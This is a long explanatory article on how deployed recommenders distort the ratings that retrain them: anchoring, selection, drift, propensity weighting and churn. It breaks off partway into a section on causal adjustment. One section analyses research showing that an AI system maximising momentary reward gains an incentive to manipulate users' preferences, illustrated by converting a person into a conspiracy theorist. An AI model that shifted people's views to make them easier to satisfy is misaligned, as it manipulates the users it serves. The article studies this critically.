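# Feedback loops between deployed recommenders and the human raters who label their training data

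## How a recommender comes to shape its own training labels

A recommender is a system that predicts how people will respond to items such as films, songs or news stories, and uses the predictions to choose or order what each person sees. It learns from records of earlier responses, some of which are deliberate judgements, such as a star rating, a vote or a category assigned to an item. A judgement becomes a label when engineers use it as the correct answer in training. Services periodically retrain their recommenders on new labels from people who have been using the previous version. That version partly determined which items they watched, and perhaps what they thought of them. This cycle, in which a system's outputs change the data that train its next version, is called a feedback loop.

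Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, point out that large platforms learn mostly from behaviour, such as purchases and plays, which they can record continuously even when nobody leaves a rating. Behavioural data is subject to the same feedback loop as ratings. But a purchase is weak evidence of liking, because the buyer has not yet tried the product. As evidence, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2022), in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*, cite the number of one-star and two-star reviews from confirmed purchasers. A rating comes afterwards and is usually the service's best record of what the person thought. Damage to ratings is therefore hard to detect, because the service has no better record to check them against.

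### How ratings become predictions

The most widely used method is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's rating of an item from many people's ratings of many items, without needing a description of the items. *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics* (Koren, 2009) starts with a baseline prediction that ignores how well the person's tastes match the item. Suppose the average rating over all films is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* usually gets 0.5 stars more than the average film, and Joe gives 0.3 stars less than most people. The baseline prediction for Joe's rating of *Titanic* is 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars.

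The system then considers how well the film suits the person. A magazine version of Koren's paper uses *Saving Private Ryan* as an example. Its "neighbours" are films that tend to get similar scores from the same people, perhaps other war films or other films with Tom Hanks. To predict a subscriber's rating, the system looks up the neighbours that the subscriber has already rated and uses those ratings to adjust its guess up or down.

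Every term in that sum comes from ratings, so one person's label affects predictions for other people. A new rating of *Titanic* shifts the film's average, which enters everybody's predictions for it, and also shifts which films count as its neighbours. The ratings are also sparse. Netflix released more than 100 million, covering about 480,000 customers and 17,770 films, but 99% of the possible customer–film pairs had no rating. The recommender has to predict the missing ratings from the other 1%, so its predictions depend a good deal on how those ratings came about.

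The labelling pool is the group of people whose judgements become labels. On Netflix, they were the paying customers. On Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote on them, they are unpaid volunteers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1.26 million of their votes. A company can also pay annotators to label items it assigns. Because these annotators do not choose what they rate, the system cannot influence their labels by affecting that choice. It can still influence them if the labelling screen shows the model's guess, or if the annotators use the service at home.

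### Once round the loop

Suppose Ana subscribes to a film service that shows a predicted rating beside every title, on a scale from 1 to 5 stars that allows decimals. She would give one of its films, a slow family drama, 3 stars if the service had never influenced her. The service predicts that she will give it 4. It starts from a baseline of 3.9, the same as Joe's for *Titanic*, and adds 0.1 because the film seems to match her earlier ratings.

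Based on the prediction, the service places the drama near the top of Ana's screen and displays the 4 next to it. She picks it without scrolling to the films further down. When it ends, the service asks for a rating and she gives one. The next retraining includes her rating, which changes the model's predictions for her and for people whose ratings resemble hers. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) divides this loop into three stages: serving (from model to user), collection (from user to data) and learning (from data to model). It places distortions of the data in the collection stage, though what happens there depends heavily on what the model has just served.

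So far, the loop could be working as intended. The prediction was one star too high, and if the rater gives a 3, training on that label would lower the next prediction. The correction depends on the rater giving that label.

### Two conditions on the labels

Adomavicius and colleagues name two properties that ratings need to serve as correct answers. The first is representativeness, which means that the user-item pairs in the data should be a random, or at least an unbiased, sample of all possible pairs. Their example of a failure is a general film service that has only teenagers' ratings of horror films. The second is independence, which means that a rating should depend only on the user's judgement of the item, not on the system's prediction.

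Recommenders break the first condition by design, since they exist to influence what people choose. The condition would fail to some extent even without them, because people watch trailers, ask friends and pick what they expect to enjoy. Nobody sets out to break independence, however. The service is meant to influence Ana before she watches the drama, but the engineers assume that the influence stops once she has watched it. They then use her rating both to score the model's old predictions and to train it to make new ones, so a failure of independence corrupts both the test and the model.

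### Four ways deployment changes the labels

Selection is the system's effect on who gives ratings and which items they rate. Suppose half the subscribers would give the drama 4 stars and the other half would give it 2, for an average of 3. If the service recommends it only to the first half, and only they watch it, the recorded average is 4, although every rating is sincere. Selection can also hide predictions that are too low. If the service had predicted a 2 for Ana, she would never have seen the drama, and no rating would have exposed the mistake. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem in lending, where lenders learn about repayment only from the people who got loans.

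*Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a small example of how this feedback loop can mislead a recommender. The recommender infers from early ratings that two users both like dramas. The ratings produced by its later recommendations keep confirming that inference, so it treats the two users as alike even though their preferences differ. A recommender whose suggestions do not depend on past ratings collects the evidence needed to tell them apart.

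The labelling pool can also shrink. Pagan and colleagues describe speech recognition products that work badly for non-native speakers. Those speakers stop using the products, so new training data come only from native speakers, and the next version may work even worse for the people who left. Similarly, when a subscriber cancels the film service after a month of poor suggestions, the service never receives the low ratings that person would have given.

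Anchoring, by contrast, shifts the rating a person gives a film they have already seen toward the prediction displayed on the screen. In experiments that Adomavicius and colleagues summarise, moving the displayed prediction by one star moved the average rating by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. If Ana, whose screen showed a 4 for a film she thinks is a 3, were affected to the same degree, she would enter 3.35. The prediction would then look wrong by 0.65 stars instead of 1, and an engineer who checked accuracy against such ratings would overestimate it. Cosley and colleagues had already warned of this problem in *Is seeing believing?* (2003). Pagan and colleagues give a parallel from lending, where a bank that predicts a default charges a higher interest rate, which makes the default more likely.

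The third change is slower and affects the rater's standard, which is the quality an item must reach before the rater calls it acceptable or gives it a certain score. After a year of well-chosen films, Ana may have become harder to please. When she rates the drama again, with no prediction on the screen, she gives it 2.5. She still ranks it in the same place among the other films, but all her scores have fallen together. Koren describes the same change in a customer whose 3 stars once meant a neutral opinion and now mean dissatisfaction. An algorithm that treats the old and new 3-star ratings as equal will misinterpret one of them.

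Or Ana's taste may have changed, rather than how strictly she scores. The service kept recommending slow dramas, she watched a lot of them, and she has come to like them. Her 4 for the film now reflects her actual taste, and the thrillers she used to prefer have dropped in her ranking. Pagan and colleagues treat this as a loop through the individual, and their example is a news recommender whose choice of articles shifts a reader's opinion on a political issue. Ana's 4 may not be an error. That depends on whether the labels should represent her current taste or the taste she would have had without the service.

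Read literally, the independence condition covers only anchoring, because it concerns the system's prediction for the item being rated. If the predicted 4 were hidden from Ana, her 3.35 would return to 3. Her stricter 2.5 and her sincere 4 would not change, because a year of other films produced them. The effects can also offset each other. If anchoring adds 0.35 to Ana's rating and a stricter standard subtracts 0.35, she enters 3 and the label looks sound, but she would rate a film shown without a prediction 0.35 too low.

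### Drift with and without the recommender

Drift is a change over time in the labels that the labelling pool would give the same items. Some drift would happen without a recommender. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes exogenous shifts, which come from outside a deployed model, from endogenous ones, which its deployment causes. In a hospital, an ageing population causes an exogenous shift, while a triage model that alters which patients arrive, and when, causes an endogenous one. On the film service, Ana might grow stricter because films have improved or because she also subscribes to a rival. Her ratings would then fall, and changing the recommender would not prevent it.

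Netflix's data show how hard it can be to separate a recommender's effect on ratings from a change in how people rate. In early 2004 the mean rating jumped from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren ruled out an influx of less discerning new customers, because customers who had been rating since before 2003 showed a strong jump too. That left two explanations, better matching of customers to films and a general change in how people used the stars. He fitted a model that varied over time and split its predictions into a baseline and a part for how well the customer matched the film. The match part climbed steadily from early 2004, which fits an improving recommender; Netflix's suggestions drove 60% of its rentals. The baseline made a single jump at about the same date. Koren left the cause open, though he suggested that Netflix might have changed the wording attached to the stars, from something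 like "superb movie" to "loved it".

On that reading, the recommender accounts for part of the rise and something else for the rest. Even the recommender's part is less certain than it looks, because the match component of Koren's model includes each customer's preferences as they change over time. Customers whose taste had moved towards whatever Netflix recommended would therefore raise that component, just as better matching would. Better matching is a form of selection, and it needs a different remedy from a change in taste.

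A flat average does not prove that nothing has changed. *MovieLens Datasets*, from GroupLens, the University of Minnesota laboratory behind the film recommender MovieLens, reports a surprisingly consistent distribution of ratings over 17 years, despite redesigns and a steady turnover of members. This is evidence against a large one-way shift in scores, but it does not rule out changes that offset each other. The Arena study by Chen and colleagues found such a case. When voters compared the same two unchanged models again, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Across the whole platform, that share hardly changed, from 19.4% in May 2023 to 20.6% in August 2024, while the models on offer got much better. The pattern is consistent with voters raising their standards as AI in general improves. The study does not show that Arena itself made its voters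 stricter, and they may well have become stricter without it.

An unaffected reference group would settle such cases. These are raters whom the system has not influenced, so their labels show what everyone's would have been without it. The most direct way to get such a group is a holdout, a set of people whom the service keeps away from the recommender. Suppose subscribers' average rating of the drama rises from 3.0 to 3.3 over a year, while a comparable holdout's average rises from 3.0 to 3.1. Outside events reached both groups, so the recommender accounts for about 0.2 of the rise.

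Without the holdout, the 0.3 change could be 0.2 from the recommender and 0.1 from outside, all from the recommender, or a recommender effect of 0.5 offset by an outside fall of 0.2. Ten million more ratings from the same subscribers would measure the total more precisely but would not help choose among these explanations. In statistical terms, the recommender's share is not identifiable, which means that no amount of such data would fix a single value for it under the stated assumptions. A service that has shown its predictions to everyone since launch is in this position, and anyone who relies on its labels needs another way to estimate the outside effect. Films that never change or subscribers who joined last week could provide an estimate, but only under a further assumption about the raters.

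## Deciding whose judgement the labels should represent

Before correcting a label, an engineer has to decide what the correct label is. A reference group of raters unaffected by the recommender would show how Ana would have rated the family drama without it, but that may not be the right rating to train on if her new liking for slow dramas is sincere.

The labels could plausibly represent the judgement of raters as they were before deployment, as they are now, as they would be today had the system never run, or as they would be after learning the relevant facts and having time to reflect. Each option needs different data, and each gives a wrong answer in some cases.

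### What each target gets right and wrong

Judgement from before deployment cannot have been influenced by the system, and it does not change, so results from different years are comparable. Using it requires ratings collected before launch and a model of how people at that time would have rated items released later. But raters' judgement can also improve after deployment. Suppose the people who rate a chatbot's answers used to miss invented citations and gave such answers 4 out of 5, but a year later they check the citations and give 2. Changing those 2s back to 4s would restore the earlier mistake. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues more generally against static targets, because values also change through cultural drift and from one generation to the next.

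Current judgement belongs to the people who will receive the recommendations, and overruling them is paternalistic. It is also the easiest to collect because the ratings are already arriving, although they still need correction for anchoring and selection. But it is a poor guide for someone who has slid into watching short videos until two in the morning. She may rate each one highly as it ends and wish the next day that she had seen none of them. Labels inferred from clicks and viewing time are probably worse than ratings in such cases. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that these signals over-represent fast, emotional reactions.

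Even without a recommender, a single answer is a noisy record of what a person currently thinks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session. Over two weeks at most, the 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to these comparisons 6–20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice was hard. Some had moved to simpler rules, while others seemed to vary at random. Film ratings may be more or less stable, but a service should measure their stability before attributing a changed rating to the recommender.

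The labels could represent the judgements raters would make if the system had never run. This would remove the recommender's effect and keep everything else, including any general improvement in films. A holdout group supplies these judgements directly. Without one, someone has to model how raters would have changed. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) does this by simulating users under a recommender that picks at random. In the model used in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), users return to their innate preferences when they consume less recommended content. If real users did the same, a few weeks' break would produce a reference group. But this is an assumption of the model, and it looks doubtful for someone like Ben, who gave jazz albums 2 stars until a music service introduced him to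 them properly and now gives them 5. Without the service he would still give them 2, and training on that rating would take away music he loves because he found it through a recommender.

Informed and reflective judgement handles all of these cases better. Ben keeps his jazz, the raters go on checking citations, and the late-night viewer can disown the videos. But the data is hard to get, because somebody must decide what the raters should know and how long they should think. *Compass* (2026) describes a browser extension that prompts people scrolling through YouTube Shorts to reflect on what they want, then simulates engagement to steer the feed towards their answers. These people are reflecting while scrolling through a feed that has already influenced them, and telling them so may not help much. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted decisions, recognising a personalised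 AI's influence did not appear to help participants resist it.

A viewer's reflective judgement can also be a poor guide to what she wants on an ordinary evening. She may sincerely believe that she should watch more documentaries and still want a comedy on Friday night. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layered, with immediate wants at one level and goals, identity and values at others. They point out that it is unclear which layer should have authority when they conflict.

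### A formal comparison of the choices

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies which version of a person an AI system should try to satisfy when its actions can change that person. It starts from the Markov decision process, a standard model in which, at each step, the system takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. The paper adds the person's cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates the system's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function. An action can change θ as well as the world, so the same person may score the same action differently once θ has changed.

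In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and seeing the theories at −100. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then scores seeing them at +100. If each step gets the score Bob gives it at the time, showing him the theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and doing nothing three times earns 30, so a system that maximises the total will convert him.

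No course of action is best according to both versions of Bob, so the designer has to choose whose scores count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose:

| Objective | Whose scores count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Rewards changing people so that they are easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores any objections the person had earlier |
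| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or leave the later person miserable |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person as they would have been at each step without the system | Gives up on improving the person's natural course, and can still reward unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system leaves their natural course unchanged | May permit little except inaction |
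| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Can still reward clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to pick the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become; none may do worse than under inaction | May permit only inaction |

Four of these roughly match the labelling targets. Initial reward corresponds to judgement before deployment, real-time reward to current judgement, natural-shifts reward to what judgement would be if the system had never run, and privileged reward to informed judgement.

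Maximising initial reward can keep a person in a life he hates. This weakness is perhaps the least obvious, since a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to change them. Derek, for example, wants to be a poet but would hate the life if he had it. A system that maximises his initial scores pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, although he now scores every step at −10. Natural-shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition if left alone.

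ParetoUD avoids this by rejecting any policy that some version of the person would score below doing nothing. Of the policies that remain, it then rules out any for which another would be better for one version and no worse for the rest. For Bob, the only option left is to do nothing. Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be much use.

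They also give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and does not want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once it does, she feels energetic and wants more nudges. Many people who object to converting Bob would approve of nudging Diana, yet a rule based only on the scores must treat the two cases alike. Likewise, a complete record of raters' labels before and after deployment would not show whether a change came from learning or manipulation, so somebody has to judge how it came about.

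These examples are small and invented. They prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would fail in a real service, and the researchers themselves judged which influence is acceptable. The paper is also about what a system should maximise. Using labels only to measure a model gives it no incentive to change anyone. The incentive appears when engineers use the labels to train a system or to choose which version to deploy. Periodic retraining does not reliably remove it, because once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, his new labels will favour more conspiracy theories.

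In a direct reply to this work, Kanwal and Tran accept that preferences change and that systems change them, but deny that influence is bad in itself or that a system could avoid it. They think ParetoUD is so conservative that it would often recommend inaction in practice. That is plausible, but their claim that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD is too strong. Inaction always passes the first test, because it cannot score below itself, but it fails the second whenever some other permitted policy is better for one version of the person and no worse for the others. In one of the 2024 paper's examples, a system that follows ParetoUD persuades a man to drink more water.

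Their alternative is to maximise the person's estimated well-being while limiting conflict between the layers of preference, shifts in the person's preferences and beliefs, and the person's regret about the outcome. The limit on regret would not protect the converted Bob, because it relies on the person as they are at the end, when he regrets nothing. The limit on shifting preferences would have to protect him, and somebody has to decide how large a shift to allow. Kanwal and Tran offer this as a sketch to build on. Designers would still face the hard choice when setting the limits, but they could at least state it openly.

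### Is unaffected judgement the right standard?

Much of the worry about feedback loops rests on an argument like this:

1. A label should record the rater's own judgement of the item.
2. When a recommender influences a judgement, it corrupts it.
3. Raters whom the recommender has not influenced are free of that corruption.
4. So labels should match the ratings that those people would give.

Premise 1 is close to the independence condition and is reasonable for matters of taste. But a factual label, such as whether a citation is real, should record the truth, and the rater's own judgement matters only as a way of finding it.

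Premise 3 is true only of this recommender's influence. People in a holdout still have friends, see advertisements and use rival services. The way a rating is requested can affect it too. Kanwal and Tran cite the classic finding that people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Since a holdout removes only one of these influences, the argument is incomplete without a reason for singling that one out.

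Influence does not always corrupt judgement, so Premise 2 is false as a general claim and cannot supply the reason. Ben has heard a lot of jazz and now hears things in it that he used to miss. If a music teacher had caused the same change, people would call it education. The raters who learned to check citations have become more accurate, partly through using the system whose answers they rate. If influence always corrupted judgement, the best labels would tend to come from the people with the least experience of what they were labelling.

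A narrower version of premise 2 still holds, because raters themselves would consider some of the influence an error. Nothing in the drama justifies the extra 0.35 stars that Ana gave it after seeing the predicted 4, and she would presumably take them back if someone pointed this out. Ben, by contrast, could learn exactly how the service led him to jazz and still give it 5. Adomavicius and colleagues use a similar idea when they define "preference pollution" as an effect of recommendations on stated preferences that contradicts a shared expectation of no such effect. They attribute this expectation to retailers, designers and users, though elsewhere they say only that users "likely" share it. A service could check whether its raters do by asking if they want the displayed number to influence their ratings.

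Asking people afterwards whether they approve of an influence is unreliable when the influence is strong enough to change their answer. Carroll and colleagues discuss this problem using a debate about nudges. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off as they themselves judge afterwards. Richard Pettigrew objects that manipulation could pass this test, and proposes that people should have to approve both before and after. His test protects Bob, but it also rules out nudging Diana, who objects while she is tired. It works well for anchoring, because a rater can say before seeing any prediction that she does not want to copy it. For slower changes in taste, it will sometimes reject learning that the person later values.

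A better reason to want unaffected judgement does not depend on premise 2. If a model moves people towards its predictions, their agreement with those predictions partly measures its influence. This is a problem even when people welcome the influence. Ben's 5s are sincere, but they don't prove that the service understood his taste all along, because it helped to create that taste. Unaffected raters are therefore useful for testing the model, even where they are poor guides to what its users now want.

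### Choosing a target in practice

Judgement from before deployment suits evaluation against a fixed standard, such as testing whether this year's model is better than last year's, because it cannot change between the two tests. If those early raters missed errors that people now notice, it is better to have today's informed raters score both models' outputs together, which updates the standard but keeps it the same for both models.

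When the goal is to serve current users, the labels should by default represent current judgement, with the effect of anchoring removed because raters would disown it. Ben should therefore get jazz. Where people often regret what they watch, the service should also collect reflective ratings from a sample of users and give those ratings weight when they conflict with ratings made on the spot.

Neither purpose strictly requires raters who have never been exposed to the recommender. A service without such a holdout can still rescore old outputs, hide its predictions while people rate, or ask raters for considered judgements. But it will have real difficulty working out how much of the drift its recommender caused.

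A service should report results against both the fixed standard and current judgement when the two could lead to different decisions. Suppose the old model predicts that Ben will give an album 2 stars and the new one predicts 5. If he now gives it 5, the new model is exactly right and the old one is off by three stars, but the old model is closer to the rating he gave before he joined. The results can also differ where standards have risen, as they seem to have among Chatbot Arena's voters. A model can then improve by the old standard without satisfying today's voters any better. One figure is enough if the gap between the two results is no larger than the change seen when the same people rate the same items twice, provided the report names the standard used.

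## Correcting for who rates and which items they see

Whichever judgement the labels should represent, a service has to estimate it from the ratings it receives. Suppose a site kept only its five-star ratings. A model trained on them would predict five stars for everything. It would make no errors on ratings held back from the same data, even if people would give every unrated item one star. This thought experiment, from Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011) in *Recommender Systems*, is only a little more extreme than the YouTube data they cite, in which about 90% of ratings were the maximum.

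Statisticians call ratings missing at random when the chance that a rating is missing depends only on ratings the service recorded. If the service stops offering Ana horror films because she gave three of them one star, those recorded ratings explain the gaps. Ratings are missing not at random when the chance depends on the missing ratings themselves. For example, if Ana skips a film because its trailer bored her, her rating is missing because it would have been low.

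When ratings are missing at random, a good enough model of people's tastes doesn't need to account for why they are missing. The probability of the data splits into two factors, one for which ratings are missing and one for the values of the recorded ratings, and only the second depends on taste. When ratings are missing not at random, the probability doesn't split this way, and a model that doesn't account for why ratings are missing gives biased estimates. A raw average of the recorded ratings can mislead in both cases.

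On this definition, a recommender that chose items only from recorded ratings would leave the other ratings missing at random. Real recommenders make the problem worse because they also use clicks and viewing time, which a model of ratings leaves out, and users decide what to watch from the list. Adomavicius and colleagues point out that people click mostly on the top few search results, and that ignoring an item does not necessarily mean disliking it.

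### Three ways to lose a rating

Ana's opinion of a film becomes a label only if she still subscribes, the service shows her the film, and she chooses to watch and rate it. If 90% of people like her stay for the year, the service shows the film to half of those who stay, and a fifth of those shown it watch and rate it, the chance of a label is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.09.

The survey of recommender bias by Chen and colleagues uses "selection bias" for users' freedom to choose what they rate and "exposure bias" mainly for the effects of what they see. It also warns that researchers use these terms inconsistently. Engineers need to distinguish the causes because they have different information about each. The service decides what to show and can log the probability of showing it, but it has to estimate from people's behaviour how likely they are to rate an item and how likely they are to keep using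 the service.

### Ratings of randomly chosen songs

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, measured how much these gaps distort real ratings. They studied LaunchCast, a Yahoo! radio service that let listeners influence what it played by rating songs. In August and September 2006, they asked listeners to rate ten songs drawn at random from a list of 1,000 and gave them a 30-second clip of each. They compared these ratings with those the same people had given in ordinary use. The study had 35,786 participants, and most of the analysis covers the 5,400 who had already rated at least ten songs.

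Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. Listeners do not seem to have scored more harshly in the survey. In about 1,700 cases the same person rated the same song in both settings, and the two ratings agreed well.

The researchers then estimated how likely listeners were to rate a song in ordinary use, depending on how many stars they would give it. The probability was 1.4% for one star, 1.1% for two, 2.7% for three, 6.3% for four and 22.5% for five. A listener who would give a song five stars was therefore about 16 times as likely to rate it as one who would give it one star.

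Part of the cause was that listeners chose which songs to rate. When the researchers asked listeners how often they rated songs, 94% answered "very often" for songs they loved, 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. Rating was the only way to control what the station played, so people had little reason to rate a song they did not mind. But this does not explain why one-star ratings were so rare in the database, since most listeners said they rated songs they hated very often. Those ratings were probably rare because the station seldom played songs that listeners hated, though listeners may also have misreported their habits.

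The missing ratings also made predictions less accurate. The researchers trained models on about 218,000 ordinary ratings and tested them on 50,000 ratings of random songs. The best version of a model that ignored the missing ratings was off by 1.21 stars on average. The error fell to 0.71 when they added the estimated chances above, which came from a separate group of 400 participants who had each rated ten random songs. When the model refined those chances itself, it still beat the uncorrected model, but by much less, because it tended to treat almost every missing rating as a two. Much of the improvement therefore depended on about 4,000 random ratings.

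### Inverse propensity weighting

The propensity of a rating is the chance that the service records it. Inverse propensity weighting divides each recorded rating by its propensity, so a rating that had a one-in-five chance of being recorded counts five times.

To see why this works, let *y* be the rating a person would give, *p* its propensity, and *o* 1 if the service records the rating and 0 otherwise. The rating contributes *o* × *y*/*p* to the total. This contribution is *y*/*p* with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is *p* × *y*/*p* = *y*. If every rating has a propensity above zero, dividing the total by the number of possible ratings gives the right mean on average. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) applies the same derivation to a model's prediction errors, which lets engineers train the model as if they had an unbiased sample.

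Suppose a film service has 1,000 subscribers, half of them horror fans. The fans would give a new horror film 4.5 stars and the others would give it 2.5, so its true mean is 3.5. The service shows the film to 80% of the fans and 20% of the others, and everyone who sees it rates it.

| Group | Ratings received | Each rating | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans | 400 | 4.5 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 2,250 |
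| Others | 100 | 2.5 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 1,250 |

The raw mean is (400 × 4.5 + 100 × 2.5)/500 = 4.1. The weighted mean is the weighted total of 3,500 divided by the 1,000 subscribers, or 3.5.

Now suppose the service never shows the film to the others, so the data contain only 400 ratings of 4.5. Dividing the fans' weighted total by 1,000 gives 2.25, as if the others would give zero stars, while dividing by the sum of the weights gives 4.5, as if they agreed with the fans. Weighting can't fix this because there are no ratings from the others to weight. On a scale from 1 to 5, the true mean could be anything from 2.75 to 4.75. This is a failure of overlap, and the service has to prevent it before collecting the data, for example by showing a few films at random.

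A very small chance of exposure is enough in principle but gives unstable results. If the service shows the film to 2% of the others, it can expect ten ratings from them, each with a weight of 50. If those ten people happen to average 3 stars instead of 2.5, the estimate for all subscribers rises by 0.25. Engineers often cap large weights to limit such swings, but this brings back some of the original bias.

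The propensities also have to be right. Suppose half of the 500 others would give the film 3.5 and half 1.5, and friends' advice makes the first half more likely to watch it. The first half has a 30% chance of rating it and the second half 10%, but the service can measure only the 20% average. It receives 75 ratings of 3.5 and 25 of 1.5, counts each rating five times, and estimates a mean of 3.75 for the film. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) proves that weighting remains biased when unmeasured factors like this affect both the rating and the chance of recording it. It also shows that using a few unbiased ratings only to choose between propensity models does not solve the problem, and its proposed method uses them in training as well.

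Exposure is the easiest part to correct for because the service can log the probability that it shows each item. The choice to rate is harder because it may depend on the rater's opinion of the item. A service can estimate that dependence from a random sample like the LaunchCast one. With the rating probabilities estimated from LaunchCast, a one-star rating would get a weight of about 71 and a five-star rating about 4.4. These weights would not apply to a film service where people have other reasons to rate.

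### Raters who leave

If 50 horror fans and 50 other users join a service each month, and 5% of the fans and 10% of the others leave each month, the service will settle at 1,000 fans and 500 others. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) studies this effect when users also differ in ways the system cannot observe. In its model, the system can distinguish two segments, but each contains two types of user that it cannot tell apart. If one type leaves faster, the mix of types in a segment will differ from the mix that joined, and weighting by segment will not correct the difference.

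Retraining can make the imbalance grow. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) simulates a classifier that serves two groups of 1,000 people each. The classifier is about equally accurate for both groups at first, and each person's chance of staying is one minus their group's error rate. Random variation eventually leaves one group with slightly fewer people in the training data. The next classifier, trained to minimise average error, fits the larger group better at the expense of the smaller, whose members then leave faster. After 500 rounds the smaller group has almost disappeared from the data. The average error does little to reveal the problem because it includes fewer and fewer of the people who are badly served.

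In a simulated recommender, Pagan and colleagues found that one of two groups ended up with 8.9% of the users. Within both groups, only people with a strong interest in the content stayed. Part of the imbalance comes from how the simulation replaces people who leave. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), which includes a version of the same case study, explains that a newcomer's chance of belonging to a group equals that group's current share of users. This rule represents people's tendency to join services used by others like them, but it also gives a shrinking group fewer replacements. A service that recruited equally from both groups might see a smaller gap.

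These are simulations, so they show how retraining could drive a group away, but not how often it does. The reason people leave also matters. In *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), users of a speaker-verification system stay if it classifies them correctly, while loan applicants stay if they get the loan. A lender could therefore lose a group even if it predicts that group's defaults accurately.

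Labels need correcting for departures if they are meant to show what the original subscribers would think without the recommender, but not if they are only used to serve current subscribers. In the example with equal numbers joining, the correction would give the others' ratings twice the weight of the fans'. But the people who stayed are probably more satisfied than those who left, so the service should also ask a random sample of former subscribers to rate some films.

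### Estimating exposure from rating histories

Outside researchers rarely have a service's logs of which items it showed and with what probability. In *Correcting the User Feedback-Loop Bias for Recommendation Systems*, Pan, Cui and colleagues (2021) tried to reconstruct those probabilities from the order in which people rated items.

The researchers started with MovieLens, which asked new members to rate 15 films before it personalised their recommendations. Average ratings were fairly low for the first 15 films, jumped at the 16th and then gradually declined. The researchers think the recommender had begun to find films each member would like, and they guess that it offered the best ones first. This explanation is plausible, but if the site also began to display predicted ratings at that point, anchoring could account for some of the jump.

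Their method uses a neural network to estimate, from a member's ratings so far, the chance that each film will be the next one the member rates. These chances change after every rating, whereas earlier methods gave each film, or each pair of member and film, a fixed chance. The researchers then train a separate model to predict ratings, weighting each rating by the inverse of its estimated chance. They trained on members' 16th to 45th ratings and tested on the first 15, which the personalised recommender had not influenced. They repeated the experiment on Goodreads, a book site that asked new members for 20 ratings first.

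The table gives the mean squared error of the predictions, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual ratings.

| Data | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, 2005–2008 | 1.135 | 1.116 |
| MovieLens, 2006–2010 | 1.320 | 1.275 |
| MovieLens, 2007–2011 | 1.388 | 1.341 |
| Goodreads, 2011–2012 | 2.819 | 2.766 |
| Goodreads, 2013–2014 | 3.240 | 3.227 |
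| Goodreads, 2015–2017 | 3.815 | 3.798 |

The error in predicted ratings fell by about 2–3% on MovieLens and by 0.4–1.9% on Goodreads. In two of the three MovieLens periods, the improvement was about the same size as the variation between repeated runs. The network was much better than two simpler methods at predicting what people would rate next, scoring 0.44 to 0.47 on one measure on MovieLens, against 0.28 to 0.30 for the better of the two. So a large improvement in estimating exposure produced only a small improvement in predicting ratings. Pan and colleagues suggest that on Goodreads the instability of the weights cancelled out the benefit of reducing bias, even though they had capped extreme weights.

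The test could also have missed some of the benefit. New members still chose which films to rate, so the first 15 ratings are not a random sample. The researchers left this choice out of their model because they knew of no public dataset that had ratings of randomly chosen films and recorded the order in which people gave them. They also kept only MovieLens members with at least 65 ratings, which excluded everyone who gave up early. The test ratings came before the training ratings, so a good model would look worse if a member had grown stricter in between.

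### Adjusting for the recommender's own predictions

A service that logs its recommendations does not have to guess how likely each user was to be shown each item. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, by Krauth, Wang and Jordan, uses this fact in a method called causal adjustment for feedback loops (CAFL), which corrects for feedback over many rounds of retraining.

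The analysis begins with a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one thing to another means that the first affects the second. In each round, the model's current estimate of everyone's preferences determines the recommendations. The recommendations affect which items get rated, and the model uses both the recommendations and the ratings to make its next estimate. People's true preferences affect their ratings in every round. In this graph, past ratings can influence new recommendations only through the model's estimate.

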